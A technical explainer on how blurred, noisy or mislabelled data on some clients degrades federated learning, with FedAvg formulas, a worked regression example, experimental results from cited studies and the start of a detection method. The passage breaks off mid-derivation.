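# How Corrupted Client Data Degrades Federated Learning and Spreads Between Clients

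## Federated learning and the kinds of bad data found in it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. The clients may be millions of phones or a few dozen hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines the clients' models into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Google has since used federated learning for next-word prediction in its phone keyboard, and Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used it across hospitals in many countries in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*. In *Federated Learning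 in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) still count FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in real systems.

Some clients will hold bad data, such as blurred photographs, garbled text or wrong labels. The server averages their model updates with everyone else's and sends the result back to every client.

### One round of FedAvg

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps.

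1. The server picks a random set of available clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
3. Each client trains that model on its own examples. It takes a small batch, works out which way the parameters must move to reduce the error on the batch, moves them slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch, often for several passes over its data.
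4. The clients send back their new parameters, and the server averages them, weighting each client by its number of examples.
5. The average becomes the global model for the next round.

A phone application typically needs 500 to 10,000 such rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each. (Some systems exchange predictions instead of parameters, so that clients with different models can still learn from one another.)

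The quantity that FedAvg tries to make small is a weighted sum of the clients' errors:

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $K$ for the number of clients, $n_k$ for the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ for the total number of examples. $F_k(w)$ is the loss, a measure of error, averaged over client $k$'s own examples. If every client took part and made exactly one step using all its data, averaging the results would equal one step on the pooled data. This is no longer true when clients take many local steps, but McMahan and colleagues accept the difference because the extra local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

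Two features of the formula let bad data affect the model. The weight $n_k/n$ depends only on how many examples a client has, so a phone with 1,000 blurred photographs counts ten times as much as a phone with 100 sharp ones. Each client also computes $F_k$ from its own inputs and labels, including any errors in them, so minimizing $f$ partly means fitting those errors.

### Why the server cannot look

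An engineer who suspects bad data in an ordinary data centre can open the files. Federated learning is designed to prevent this access, because the data are private messages or medical records that their owners are not allowed or not willing to hand over. *FB-NLL* (2026), a paper on wrong labels, notes that data quality varies with how each user collects the data and that no central node can monitor it.

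The server also now receives less information about individual clients. In early systems, it received each client's update separately. Daly and colleagues describe how, in the practice of 2021 to 2024, secure aggregation could use a cryptographic protocol to give the server the sum of many updates while hiding each individual one. This improves privacy but removes one of the few places where a faulty client might have been detected.

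Avent and colleagues give the example of a software bug that inverts the pixels of an image or runs words together. Standard tools would often find such a bug in a data centre, but a federated server cannot detect it directly. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* reports the same problem in hospitals, where some bad data was noticed only because the model performed worse at particular sites. People then had to inspect the data by hand to find invalid samples that the validation workflow had missed. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) calls for quality assurance that works on distributed training data.

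### Sorting the faults

A training example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat". Faults can enter at several points from data collection to training, some damaging the input and others the label.

| Where the fault arises | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A cheap camera takes coarse pictures, which software then enlarges | Input |
| Compression | Heavy JPEG compression leaves blocks and smears | Input |
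| Storage | A blank image replaces a lost photograph but keeps its label | Link between input and label |
| Preprocessing | A bug inverts the pixels or joins separate words | Input |
| Labelling | A user marks a good recommendation as irrelevant by accident | Label |

A broken link between an input and its label is easy to confuse with a bad input. A noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the label "cat" is still correct. In *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, Li, Funk and colleagues (2024) tested broken links by replacing images with black patches, random noise or pictures from an image generator while keeping the old labels. A generated picture may be sharp and its label may be one of the valid classes, but the label is unrelated to the picture.

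Whether a fault changes the image or the label also determines how it can be found. Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, trained an image classifier across ten clients, once on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and once on SVHN (digits from house numbers). They added random noise to some images or, in separate runs, gave some images wrong labels. Then they compared two warning signs inside each affected client: the model's uncertainty about the image, and its loss, which is high when the model gives the attached label little probability. Their score is the chance that a corrupted example ranks as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On wrong labels, uncertainty scored 0.49 to 0.50, because a model can classify a clear photograph of a cat confidently whatever label is attached. Loss scored 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95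 on SVHN. On noisy images, the best uncertainty measure reached only 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on SVHN, and loss reached 0.64 on both.

### Bad data, unusual data and attacks

Data differ between clients even when they contain no errors. Avent and colleagues give the examples of kangaroos, which appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos, and parked cars, which are covered in snow only in some places. Such data are called heterogeneous, or "non-IID". Usage varies, and *FL-CLEANER* (2025) also counts "quality skew", meaning uneven data quality between clients, as a kind of heterogeneity. Keeping corruption separate is useful in practice, because the model should learn from photographs of snow-covered cars but not from mislabelled ones.

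In an attack, someone damages the model on purpose, either by altering a client's training data or by sending the server made-up parameters. A corrupted client, by contrast, follows the protocol but has distorted inputs or wrong labels. The same wrong label produces the same update whether someone entered it by mistake or on purpose, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses one model of corrupted updates for both, whatever their cause. However, an attacker can choose errors that all push the model the same way, while accidental errors are more likely to push it in different directions, unless many clients have the same camera fault or software bug.

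These cases are hard for the server to tell apart because, at most, it can see that one client's update differs from the others, and it may not be able to see individual updates at all. When two users label the same input differently, even access to their data may not show whether one of them is wrong or they have different tastes.

Scott and colleagues measured how far ordinary differences between clients can mislead. They took the groups of clients that were corrupted in some runs and ranked the same clients in matching runs where every client was clean. The scores should have been near 0.5, but on CIFAR-10 the lowest was 0.36 and the highest 0.67, while SVHN gave scores between 0.45 and 0.66. Heavily mislabelled clients still stood out when each client reported the global model's accuracy on its own labels.

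Mistaking one kind of bad data for another can reduce accuracy, because the remedies conflict. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, simulated federations of 100 clients. Excluding the affected clients lowered accuracy when a tenth of clients held only a few of the ten classes, but raised it when 80% of clients had systematically wrong labels. Their server scores each client by testing the client's model on a small dataset that the server holds. Clients with few classes and clients with many wrong labels both score lower, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot distinguish between them. This method also requires the server to see each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents.

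### How much, how often, how badly

"Thirty percent noise" can mean several things in this literature, and three measures keep them apart.

The corruption level is the share of the total averaging weight that corrupted clients hold, as Pillutla and colleagues define it. Suppose four hospitals have 1,000 scans each and a fifth hospital has 6,000. If only the large hospital's scanner is faulty, one client in five is corrupted, but the corruption level is 60%.

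The corruption rate is the share of a single client's examples that are corrupted. A phone with 500 photographs, 200 of them mislabelled, has a rate of 40%. (Li and colleagues call this the "noise level", which invites confusion.)

Severity is how strongly a corrupted example is distorted. A number plate stays readable under a slight blur but not a heavy one, though either way the photograph counts as one corrupted example.

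The share of bad examples in the whole federation is a poor guide to the damage. This share equals level times rate, at least when all corrupted clients have the same rate. Scott and colleagues tested wrong labels on 60% of the examples at each of two clients and on 20% at each of six. If the clients are of equal size, both come to 12% of all labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.6% with two corrupted clients and 57.4% with six. On SVHN, it was 91.6% with two and 86.2% with six.

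### Four comparisons

To measure what corrupted clients do to a federation, a study needs four results on the same test:

- the accuracy with all clients clean;
- the accuracy with some clients corrupted;
- the clean-only baseline, in which only the clean clients take part;
- the local-only baseline, which a client reaches by training alone.

Many studies report just the all-clean and the corrupted result and treat the difference as the harm that bad data did. It is really a mixture. When a client's good photographs turn into blurred ones, the federation loses the good photographs and also gains the blurred ones. Writing $A$ for accuracy,

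$$A_{\text{all clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}=(A_{\text{all clean}}-A_{\text{clean-only}})+(A_{\text{clean-only}}-A_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The first bracket measures the harm from losing good data, which would occur even if the corrupted clients were left out. The second measures the additional harm from including their bad data. If the second is negative, including the bad data is better than leaving those clients out.

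Li and colleagues provide the numbers for a rough version of this calculation. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 15 of which had only images with severe blur or contrast distortion. They used FedNova, a variant of FedAvg that adjusts for clients doing different amounts of local training.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Similar data on every client | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| All clients clean | 90.14% | 85.52% |
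| 15 of 20 corrupted | 81.45% | 82.16% |
| Corrupted clients given zero weight | 82.82% | 75.31% |
| Cost of losing good data | 7.32 points | 10.21 points |
| Harm done by bad data | 1.37 points | −6.85 points |

With similar data on every client, accuracy fell by almost 9 points, and more than 7 of them came from the missing good images. With heterogeneous data, the distorted images helped. Without them the model did nearly 7 points worse, probably because the five clean clients had too few examples of some classes. This split is approximate because Li and colleagues doubled the clean clients' weights in the zero-weight runs, so those runs are only close to a true clean-only baseline, and because the all-clean figure for heterogeneous data comes from plain FedAvg. The change from harm to benefit is large enough that these details may not explain it, but a proper clean-only run would be better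 evidence.

The same caution applies to the most striking result from Scott and colleagues. When eight of ten clients had 60% wrong labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 69.7% to 31.1%. Training on only the two clean clients would also have given less than 69.7%, and without that baseline it is unclear how much of the 39-point drop the wrong labels caused.

Comparison with the local-only baseline shows whether joining the federation helps an individual participant. If a clinic reaches 80% alone and 76% with the federation's model, joining has made it worse off, even if the federation as a whole gains.

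### The question left open in 2019

Avent and colleagues raised the possibility that standard methods such as FedAvg are "inherently robust to small amounts of noise", and called for experiments with varying amounts. The alternative was to use defences designed for attackers, such as robust aggregation, which limits the influence of outlying updates. They doubted that these defences were reliable yet, thought that many might require too much computation, and warned that unusual users can be misclassified as noisy. If plain averaging already tolerates everyday faults, a federation can avoid these problems.

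Averaging client updates can limit the effect of corrupted data, because a few corrupted clients have little weight in the average and their errors partly cancel unless they point in the same direction. However, a faulty client that returns in later rounds introduces the same faults again.

The results of Scott and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on the kind of fault. Image noise did no damage, even when it affected 60% of the images on eight of the ten clients; accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.4 points. But they tested only one severity, and they drew fresh noise each time an image was used in training. Fresh noise works like the variation that engineers deliberately add to training images to make a model more robust, whereas a real camera's noise is fixed in the saved file. Wrong labels did damage even in the mildest setting, where 20% of the examples on two of the ten clients were mislabeled,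 about 4% of the total. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on SVHN, so what counts as a "small" amount seems to vary with the task as well.

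## A worked example: three noisy sensors among ten clients

Suppose the owners of ten greenhouses want to predict plant growth, $y$, from temperature, $x$. Each greenhouse is a client with the same number of records, and all ten fit the same one-parameter model, $y=bx$. The slope $b$ is the change in growth per unit increase in temperature. Both $x$ and $y$ are deviations from their averages, scaled so that $x$ has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1 and the true slope is 1. Other factors that affect growth add a random error $e$ to $y$, also with variance 1.

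Seven greenhouses have good thermometers. The other three have poor ones that record $w=x+u$, where $u$ is independent random noise with variance 1. The growth figures are correct everywhere. The corruption level is therefore 30%, and the corruption rate at each noisy client is 100%.

### Noise in the input flattens the slope

Each client looks for the slope with the smallest average squared error. Its loss is $F(b)=\tfrac12 E[(y-bw)^2]$, where $E$ means the average over a very large dataset, and a clean client simply has $w=x$. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

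$$b\,E[w^2]-E[wy]=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b^*=\frac{E[wy]}{E[w^2]}$$

At a clean client, both averages equal 1, so the slope is 1. At a noisy client, the numerator is $E[(x+u)(x+e)]$. The noise $u$ is unrelated to $x$ and $e$, so every term except $E[x^2]$ averages to zero and the numerator is still 1. The denominator is $E[(x+u)^2]=1+1=2$, so the noisy clients fit a slope of 0.5.

When a noisy thermometer reads 2 degrees above average, the most likely explanation is 1 degree of real warmth and 1 degree of noise. Expected growth is then 1 rather than 2, as a slope of 0.5 predicts.

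Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, gives the general factor by which the slope shrinks:

$$\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_u/\sigma_x)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_x$ are the standard deviations of the noise and of the true input. The formula does not include the number of records, so collecting more does not help. Random noise in $y$ does not cause this shrinkage, because it changes neither $E[wy]$ nor $E[w^2]$. Ting also trained a small neural network on 1,000 examples and found that its predictions shrank by the same factor, to about half when the noise was as large as the signal. Penalizing large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, made no difference.

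Real measurements can be this noisy. Rutter, Millard and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables*, compared repeated measurements of the same people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They calculated the share of each variable's variance that was consistent between visits, which corresponds to the shrinkage factor above. The median share was 0.64 for 529 variables from the first visit. For C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, the share was 0.29. Years passed between visits, so some of the inconsistency is real change, and the instruments are probably better than these figures suggest.

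### The average depends on how long clients train

If every client trains until its own slope settles, and the server then averages the ten results, the global slope is $(7\times1+3\times0.5)/10=0.85$.

Now suppose that each client takes only one gradient step per round. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the step, is $b-1$ at a clean client and $2b-1$ at a noisy one. The global slope stops moving when the ten steps cancel:

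$$7(b-1)+3(2b-1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{10}{13}\approx0.77$$

Pooling all the records would give the same slope. It is further from the true slope than 0.85 is because the noisy clients have 6/13, or 46%, of the influence on the result, though they hold only 30% of the averaging weight. Their recorded temperatures have twice the variance, so a given change in slope alters their loss twice as much.

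Noisier thermometers lower the slope further. If the noise variance were 9 instead of 1, one step per round would give a slope of 0.27. Averaging fully trained models would give 0.73, and could never give less than 0.7 however noisy the three thermometers were.

FedAvg usually falls between these extremes, with several local steps per round. Write $h_k$ for the variance of client $k$'s recorded inputs (1 or 2), $b_k^*$ for its own best slope and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales each step. One step takes the client a fraction $\eta h_k$ of the remaining way to $b_k^*$. After $K$ steps from the global slope $b$, the client returns

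$$b_k^*+(1-\eta h_k)^K\,(b-b_k^*)$$

The global slope has settled when the average of these returned slopes equals $b$ itself. Solving for $b$ gives

$$b_\infty=\frac{\sum_k c_k\,b_k^*}{\sum_k c_k},\qquad c_k=1-(1-\eta h_k)^K$$

With ten steps at a rate of 0.1, $c_k$ is $1-0.9^{10}=0.651$ for a clean client and $1-0.8^{10}=0.893$ for a noisy one. The result is

$$b_\infty=\frac{7(0.651)(1)+3(0.893)(0.5)}{7(0.651)+3(0.893)}\approx0.815$$

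Local training keeps changing the clients' slopes even after the global slope has settled at 0.815. In each round, a clean client trains its slope from 0.815 up to 0.935, most of the way to its own best slope of 1, while a noisy client trains down to 0.534. The server then averages the ten slopes, gets 0.815 again, and sends it to every client, which undoes the clean clients' progress.

| Local steps per round (rate 0.1) | Final global slope |
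|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 |
| 5 | 0.793 |
| 10 | 0.815 |
| 20 | 0.837 |
| 50 | 0.849 |
| Until fully trained | 0.850 |

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, derived this fixed point for least-squares models with any number of inputs. They showed that taking more than one local step per round generally leads away from the pooled solution, unless all clients share the same best parameters. In their simulation of 25 clients whose data came from the same distribution and differed only by chance, training with 10 or 100 local steps still missed the pooled solution.

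A smaller learning rate narrows the gap. Ten steps at a rate of 0.01 bring the greenhouses to 0.775, close to the pooled 0.769. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) proves for a linear regression that a constant rate, however small, can still leave a gap.

*Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, 2026) gives the exact worst-case shift for models with a quadratic loss, such as this one. It depends on the range of the $h_k$, on how strongly the clients' gradients disagree at the pooled solution, and on how much the local steps even out the clients' pulls. For the greenhouses with ten local steps, the formula gives a maximum shift of 0.047. The actual shift, from 0.769 to 0.815, is 0.046, so this federation is close to the worst case.

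In this literature, the "wrong answer" means any answer other than the pooled one. That makes sense when all the data are valid, but here the bad sensors distort the pooled answer, and the extra local steps happen to move the slope closer to the truth. More local training is not a general defence against bad sensors, because a different fault can reverse this effect. If the three bad thermometers recorded exactly half of each temperature deviation, those clients would fit a slope of 2 and their inputs would have a variance of 0.25. One step per round would then give a slope of 1.10, while full local training would give 1.30, which is further from the truth.

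### When a clean client gains by joining

So far the datasets have been large enough to ignore sampling error. With few records, a clean client training alone gets a slope that is right on average but varies between samples, with a variance of about $1/n$ for $n$ records. Joining the federation reduces this variance but adds a bias. The expected squared error of the slope is the squared bias plus the variance, so the added squared bias can be compared directly with the reduction in variance.

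Take the average of ten fully trained models first. Its bias is 0.15, which squared is 0.0225. Each clean client's slope has variance $1/n$. Each noisy client's has $0.75/n$, because its prediction errors have variance 1.5 and its inputs have variance 2. The variance of the average is $(7\times1+3\times0.75)/100n=0.0925/n$. Joining and training alone are equally good when

$$\frac1n=0.0225+\frac{0.0925}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{0.9075}{0.0225}\approx40$$

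With fewer than about 40 records per client, a clean client does better in the federation. With more, it does better alone.

For one step per round, the squared bias is 0.0533 and the variance is about $0.109/n$ if temperatures and errors follow a normal distribution. The break-even point drops to about 17 records. With ten local steps it is about 26. (These are large-sample approximations, and exact formulas would move them by a couple of records.)

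| Expected squared error of the slope | 10 records each | 30 records each | 100 records each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean client alone | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| All ten, fully trained and averaged | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| All ten, one step per round | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Seven clean clients only, averaged | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The clean-only baseline, in the last row, performs best in every column. The noisy greenhouses add no information that the clean ones lack, since all ten have the same climate and the same plants. With heterogeneous data the result can be the opposite, as it was for Li, Funk and colleagues.

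The break-even point is very sensitive to the number of noisy clients. If only one of the ten thermometers were bad, the bias of the averaged model would be 0.05 instead of 0.15, and the break-even point would rise from 40 records to about 360, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the bias. Whether plain averaging tolerates a "small amount" of noise, as Avent and colleagues suggested it might, therefore depends partly on how much data each client has. One bad thermometer would hardly affect a client with 50 records, but a client with 5,000 would be better off training alone.

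Published theory finds the same trade-off in more general settings. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) states it as an inequality between error guarantees, where joining helps when the gain from pooled samples exceeds a penalty for the client's distance from the federation's objective. In simulations with 20 clients, *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) tracks how the best choice of partners changes as the required precision rises. When clients differed moderately, it was best to work with everyone at first, then only with similar clients, and finally alone.

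A client can also mix its local model with the global one. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) proves that, when estimating a single average, some mixture of the two always has a lower expected squared error than the local model, provided the local model has any variance. Mixing also helps in the greenhouse example. With 100 records per client, a clean client has an error of 0.0100 with its own model and 0.0234 with the fully trained average. A mixture of 71% its own slope and 29% the global one lowers the error to 0.0074. However, the best mixture depends on the global model's bias, which the client does not know.

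*A Large-Dimensional Analysis of Least-Squares Federated Learning via Generalized Total Variation Minimization* (Schnoor and Tiomoko, 2026) studies this problem for linear classifiers. The method uses an adjustable penalty to pull the models of connected clients together. At zero penalty the clients train alone, and at very high values they all share one model, which for equal datasets is the pooled solution. Schnoor and Tiomoko derive formulas for each client's expected test error at every penalty setting and use them to choose the penalty from training data.

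### What counts as an error depends on the test

All these comparisons treat 1 as the correct slope, which is right for predictions made with a good thermometer. A greenhouse that keeps its noisy thermometer will predict best with a slope of 0.5. For a slope of $b$, the average squared prediction error is $1+(1-b)^2$ on clean inputs and $1+(1-b)^2+b^2$ on noisy ones, where the 1 is the variance in growth that temperature does not explain.

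| Slope | Clean test inputs | Noisy test inputs | 70% clean, 30% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the truth) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.85 (fully trained, averaged) | 1.02 | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| 0.77 (one step per round) | 1.05 | 1.64 | 1.23 |
| 0.50 (noisy client alone) | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

On noisy inputs, the true slope is the worst of the four. The last column applies to federated learning experiments that test on data held back from every client. The test set then has the same mix of good and bad thermometers as the training set, and the pooled slope of 0.77 comes out best. On clean test data, the order of the first three slopes is reversed.

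Whether a noisy client gains by joining also depends on the test. If its owner is about to replace the thermometer, the federation's slope of 0.77 or 0.85 is a large improvement on 0.5 at any sample size. If the owner keeps the thermometer, the client does better alone once it has about ten records.

A similar problem occurs in medicine. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated clinical models whose inputs were measured differently in development and in use, for example when researchers weigh patients but doctors later ask them their weight. The mismatch distorted the predicted risks, in some cases enough to make a model clinically useless.

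### From one slope to a deep network

A single slope has to treat every reading alike. A deep network can do better by learning different responses to grainy and sharp photographs, if the grain is visible in the image. It also has many inputs that carry overlapping information. Ting's earlier paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), reports that related inputs can partly cancel one another's random noise. The shrinkage to 0.5 therefore probably overstates what the same noise in each pixel would do to an image classifier.

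Classification can be less sensitive to noise for another reason. Suppose the greenhouses only had to predict whether growth would be above or below average. Slopes of 1 and 0.77 give the same answer for every temperature, so accuracy would not change, although the model would be less confident. This may partly explain why image noise did no damage in the experiments of Scott and colleagues. Noise can still change the answers when a classifier has several inputs, because it can shrink some coefficients more than others and so tilt the boundary between the classes. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three clients and a simple linear classifier, in which random noise in one client's inputs moved the shared boundary away from the true one.

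Other differences could make deep networks more fragile. For a given dataset, training the greenhouse model leads to the same best slope from any starting point, but a deep network can reach many different solutions, and averaging two good ones can produce a bad one. A deep network also has enough parameters to memorize individual wrong labels, which a single slope cannot do. The formulas for the fixed point and the break-even sample size do not apply to deep networks, so the damage has to be measured in experiments.

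## Blurred, noisy and compressed photographs on most clients

A blurred or grainy photograph is a damaged input with a correct label. A client that trains on such photographs learns to classify them, but what it learns may not work on sharp ones. How much this harms the shared model depends on whether the task needs the details that the fault destroys.

### What the faults do to a picture

An image combines coarse patterns (low frequencies), which form the broad areas of light and colour, with fine patterns (high frequencies), which form edges and texture.

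Sensor noise adds a random amount to each pixel, which creates fine detail unrelated to the scene. *Image Quality Assessment Guided Deep Neural Networks Training* (2017) attributes this noise to cheap sensors and poor light. Blur smooths fine detail away by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. An unfocused lens causes blur, and software that removes noise can too. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone explain in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (2026) that noise adds to an image's frequency spectrum, while blur multiplies the spectrum in a way that shrinks the high frequencies.

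JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and writes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. In the next stage, which *FedPix* (2026) and other technical papers call quantization, the software divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step size of 10, a strength of 37 is stored as 4 and decoded as 40. With a step size of 50, it is decoded as 50, and any strength below 25 becomes zero. Low quality settings use large step sizes, especially for the fine patterns, so fine detail disappears first. The software also rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks no longer match where they meet, and a faint grid appears.

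### Which faults hurt a network most

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) took four networks trained on good photographs and tested them on 10,000 pictures with five kinds of distortion. Blur and noise did the most damage. Even moderate blur lowered accuracy significantly, and at the second-strongest noise level average accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still recognize the pictures easily. JPEG compression did little harm until the quality setting dropped below 10 out of 100. Reduced contrast, produced by blending the picture with plain grey, also did little harm.

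When VGG-16 processed a picture of a Persian cat, blurring the picture barely changed the first layer's responses, but the differences grew from layer to layer and were large by the last convolutional layer. Noise activated many first-layer filters at once, because those filters detect fine detail.

These networks are ten years old, and JPEG compression later proved more harmful than this test implied. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues, 2020) found that heavy compression significantly reduced accuracy across a range of common vision tasks. Both studies also concern bad images given to networks after training. In a federation with faulty cameras, the bad images are in the training data, and the finished model may have to classify good ones.

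### How distorted clients pull the model

Filters that detect texture respond weakly to blurred photographs, so a client with only blurred photographs learns to use them less and to rely more on shape and colour. The same filters respond strongly to grainy photographs, but much of that response is noise. A client with grainy photographs therefore learns to give them less weight, for the same reason that the noisy greenhouses learned a flatter slope. When the server averages these clients' models with those of the clean clients, the global model probably makes too little use of texture in sharp photographs.

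A second problem comes from batch normalization, which many image networks use. At each filter, the network subtracts the mean response and divides by the standard deviation to keep the next layer's inputs on a steady scale. During training, it calculates the mean and variance from the current batch of images. It also keeps a running record of both for later use, which FedAvg averages like any other parameters.

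Suppose that 15 of 20 equal clients have photographs with a fifth of the normal contrast. Take an edge-detecting filter whose mean response is zero on every client. The variance of its responses is 1 on the five clean clients and 0.04 on the other fifteen. During training each client divides by its own standard deviation, so the low contrast does no harm at this point in the network. The server, however, records an average variance of

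$$\frac{5\times1+15\times0.04}{20}=0.28$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.53. When the finished model divides by 0.53, responses to a clean photograph have a standard deviation of 1.89 and responses to a low-contrast one have 0.38. The later layers learned to expect 1, so the averaged record fits no client. This might be one reason why low contrast, which hardly troubled the networks of 2016, can be harmful in a federation.

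In this example, 0.28 is at least the correct variance of the pooled responses. If the clients' means differ, it is not. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation*, give the correct formula, which for large datasets is

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\left[\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2\right]$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are client $k$'s mean and variance, and $\mu$ is the mean over all clients. FedAvg leaves out the second term in the bracket. If half the clients have a mean of 0 and half a mean of 2, all with a variance of 1, FedAvg records a variance of 1 when the true figure is 2. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) points out the same error. There is a further mismatch, because each client measures its responses with its own locally trained filters, and the server then attaches the averaged record to a different, averaged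 set of filters.

Chen and colleagues designed a method for clients with different mixtures of classes. Each client measures its statistics on the downloaded global model before training, and the server combines them with the correct formula. Each client also learns how much to mix the global statistics with those of its current batch. The correct formula alone would change nothing for the low-contrast clients, since it also gives 0.28.

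### Fifteen distorted clients out of twenty

Li and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 results showed that distorted clients can sometimes help, measured the damage on six image datasets. They divided each dataset among 20 clients and distorted every image on 15 of them, so the corruption level was 75% when the data were evenly spread. For each image, they randomly picked defocus blur, Gaussian blur or reduced contrast and applied it at high severity. They chose these three distortions because these do the most harm. In each of 150 rounds, all 20 clients trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, for five passes over their data, and the server combined the models with FedAvg. The figures are averages of three runs.

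| Dataset | Images | All clean | 15 of 20 distorted | Fall in points | Fall with heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, in grey | 92.34% | 88.14% | 4.20 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects and animals, 10 classes | 90.14% | 78.62% | 11.52 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same kind, 100 classes | 64.79% | 44.58% | 20.21 | 20.26 |
| EuroSAT | Land seen from a satellite | 94.72% | 67.39% | 27.33 | 20.06 |
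| Tiny-ImageNet | Photographs, 200 classes | 53.26% | 24.32% | 28.94 | 29.98 |
| PathMNIST | Stained tissue | 87.74% | 54.80% | 32.94 | 30.41 |

The same faults caused a drop of 4 points on one dataset and 33 on another. The likely reason is what the classes look like. A blurred boot still has the outline of a boot, whereas tissue types differ mainly in texture, which blur removes. Satellite views of crops and forest are probably closer to tissue in this respect. Image size and the number of classes cannot explain the gap, because Fashion-MNIST and PathMNIST both have images of 28 by 28 pixels, and they have ten and nine classes respectively. PathMNIST also takes its test images from a different medical centre than its training images, which could make a weakened model fail more often.

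Having many classes may also do harm in another way, because telling Tiny-ImageNet's 200 kinds of object apart often depends on small details. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell by more than half, a larger share than on PathMNIST. Li and colleagues did not test these explanations. They mixed the distortions at random, so an experiment that applied one at a time would help show whether blur or low contrast did the damage on each dataset.

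The table also has no clean-only baseline, so it does not separate the harm from the distorted images from the effect of losing three quarters of the good ones.

### A few sharp photographs per client

Another set of runs varied the corruption rate at the 15 distorted clients. These runs used FedNova, with evenly spread data and high severity.

| Distorted images at each of the 15 clients | Undistorted images in the whole federation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
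|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 89.02% | 62.70% |
| 80% | 40% | 88.90% | 60.96% |
| 100% | 25% | 81.45% | 49.48% |

Raising the share of distorted images from 50% to 80% barely lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by less than 2 points on CIFAR-100. Raising the share from 80% to 100% lowered accuracy by over 7 points on CIFAR-10 and over 11 on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues did not go below 50% because they found that lower rates had a negligible effect.

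One possible explanation is that a client with some undistorted photographs still has to classify them, so local training keeps its texture filters useful and its normalization statistics closer to those of the clean clients. But the total number of undistorted images also changes from row to row. A run with 12 fully distorted clients and 8 clean ones would have 40% undistorted images, like the middle row, and comparing the two would show whether it matters that every client has some undistorted images.

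This result gives another possible reason why image noise did no damage in Scott and colleagues' experiments. Their corrupted clients always kept at least 40% of their images clean, so none of them was like the 15 clients in the bottom row. More severe distortion also lowered accuracy. When Li and colleagues distorted every image on the 15 clients, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 87.95% at medium severity and 81.45% at high severity.

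### Finding distorted clients in the first round

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called FedNS ("Federated Noise Sifting"). In the first round, each client trains as usual and also records the size of the gradient in the network's last layer for each small batch of images. It sends these numbers to the server along with its model. The server sorts the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. It labels the group with larger gradients clean and the other noisy, and gives the noisy group less weight in all later rounds.

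The gradient formula suggests why this can work. For a single image, let $h$ be the list of features that enters the last layer, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $y$ the label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The gradient for the last layer's weights is $(p-y)h^{\top}$, and the sum of its absolute values is

$$\lVert p-y\rVert_1\times\lVert h\rVert_1$$

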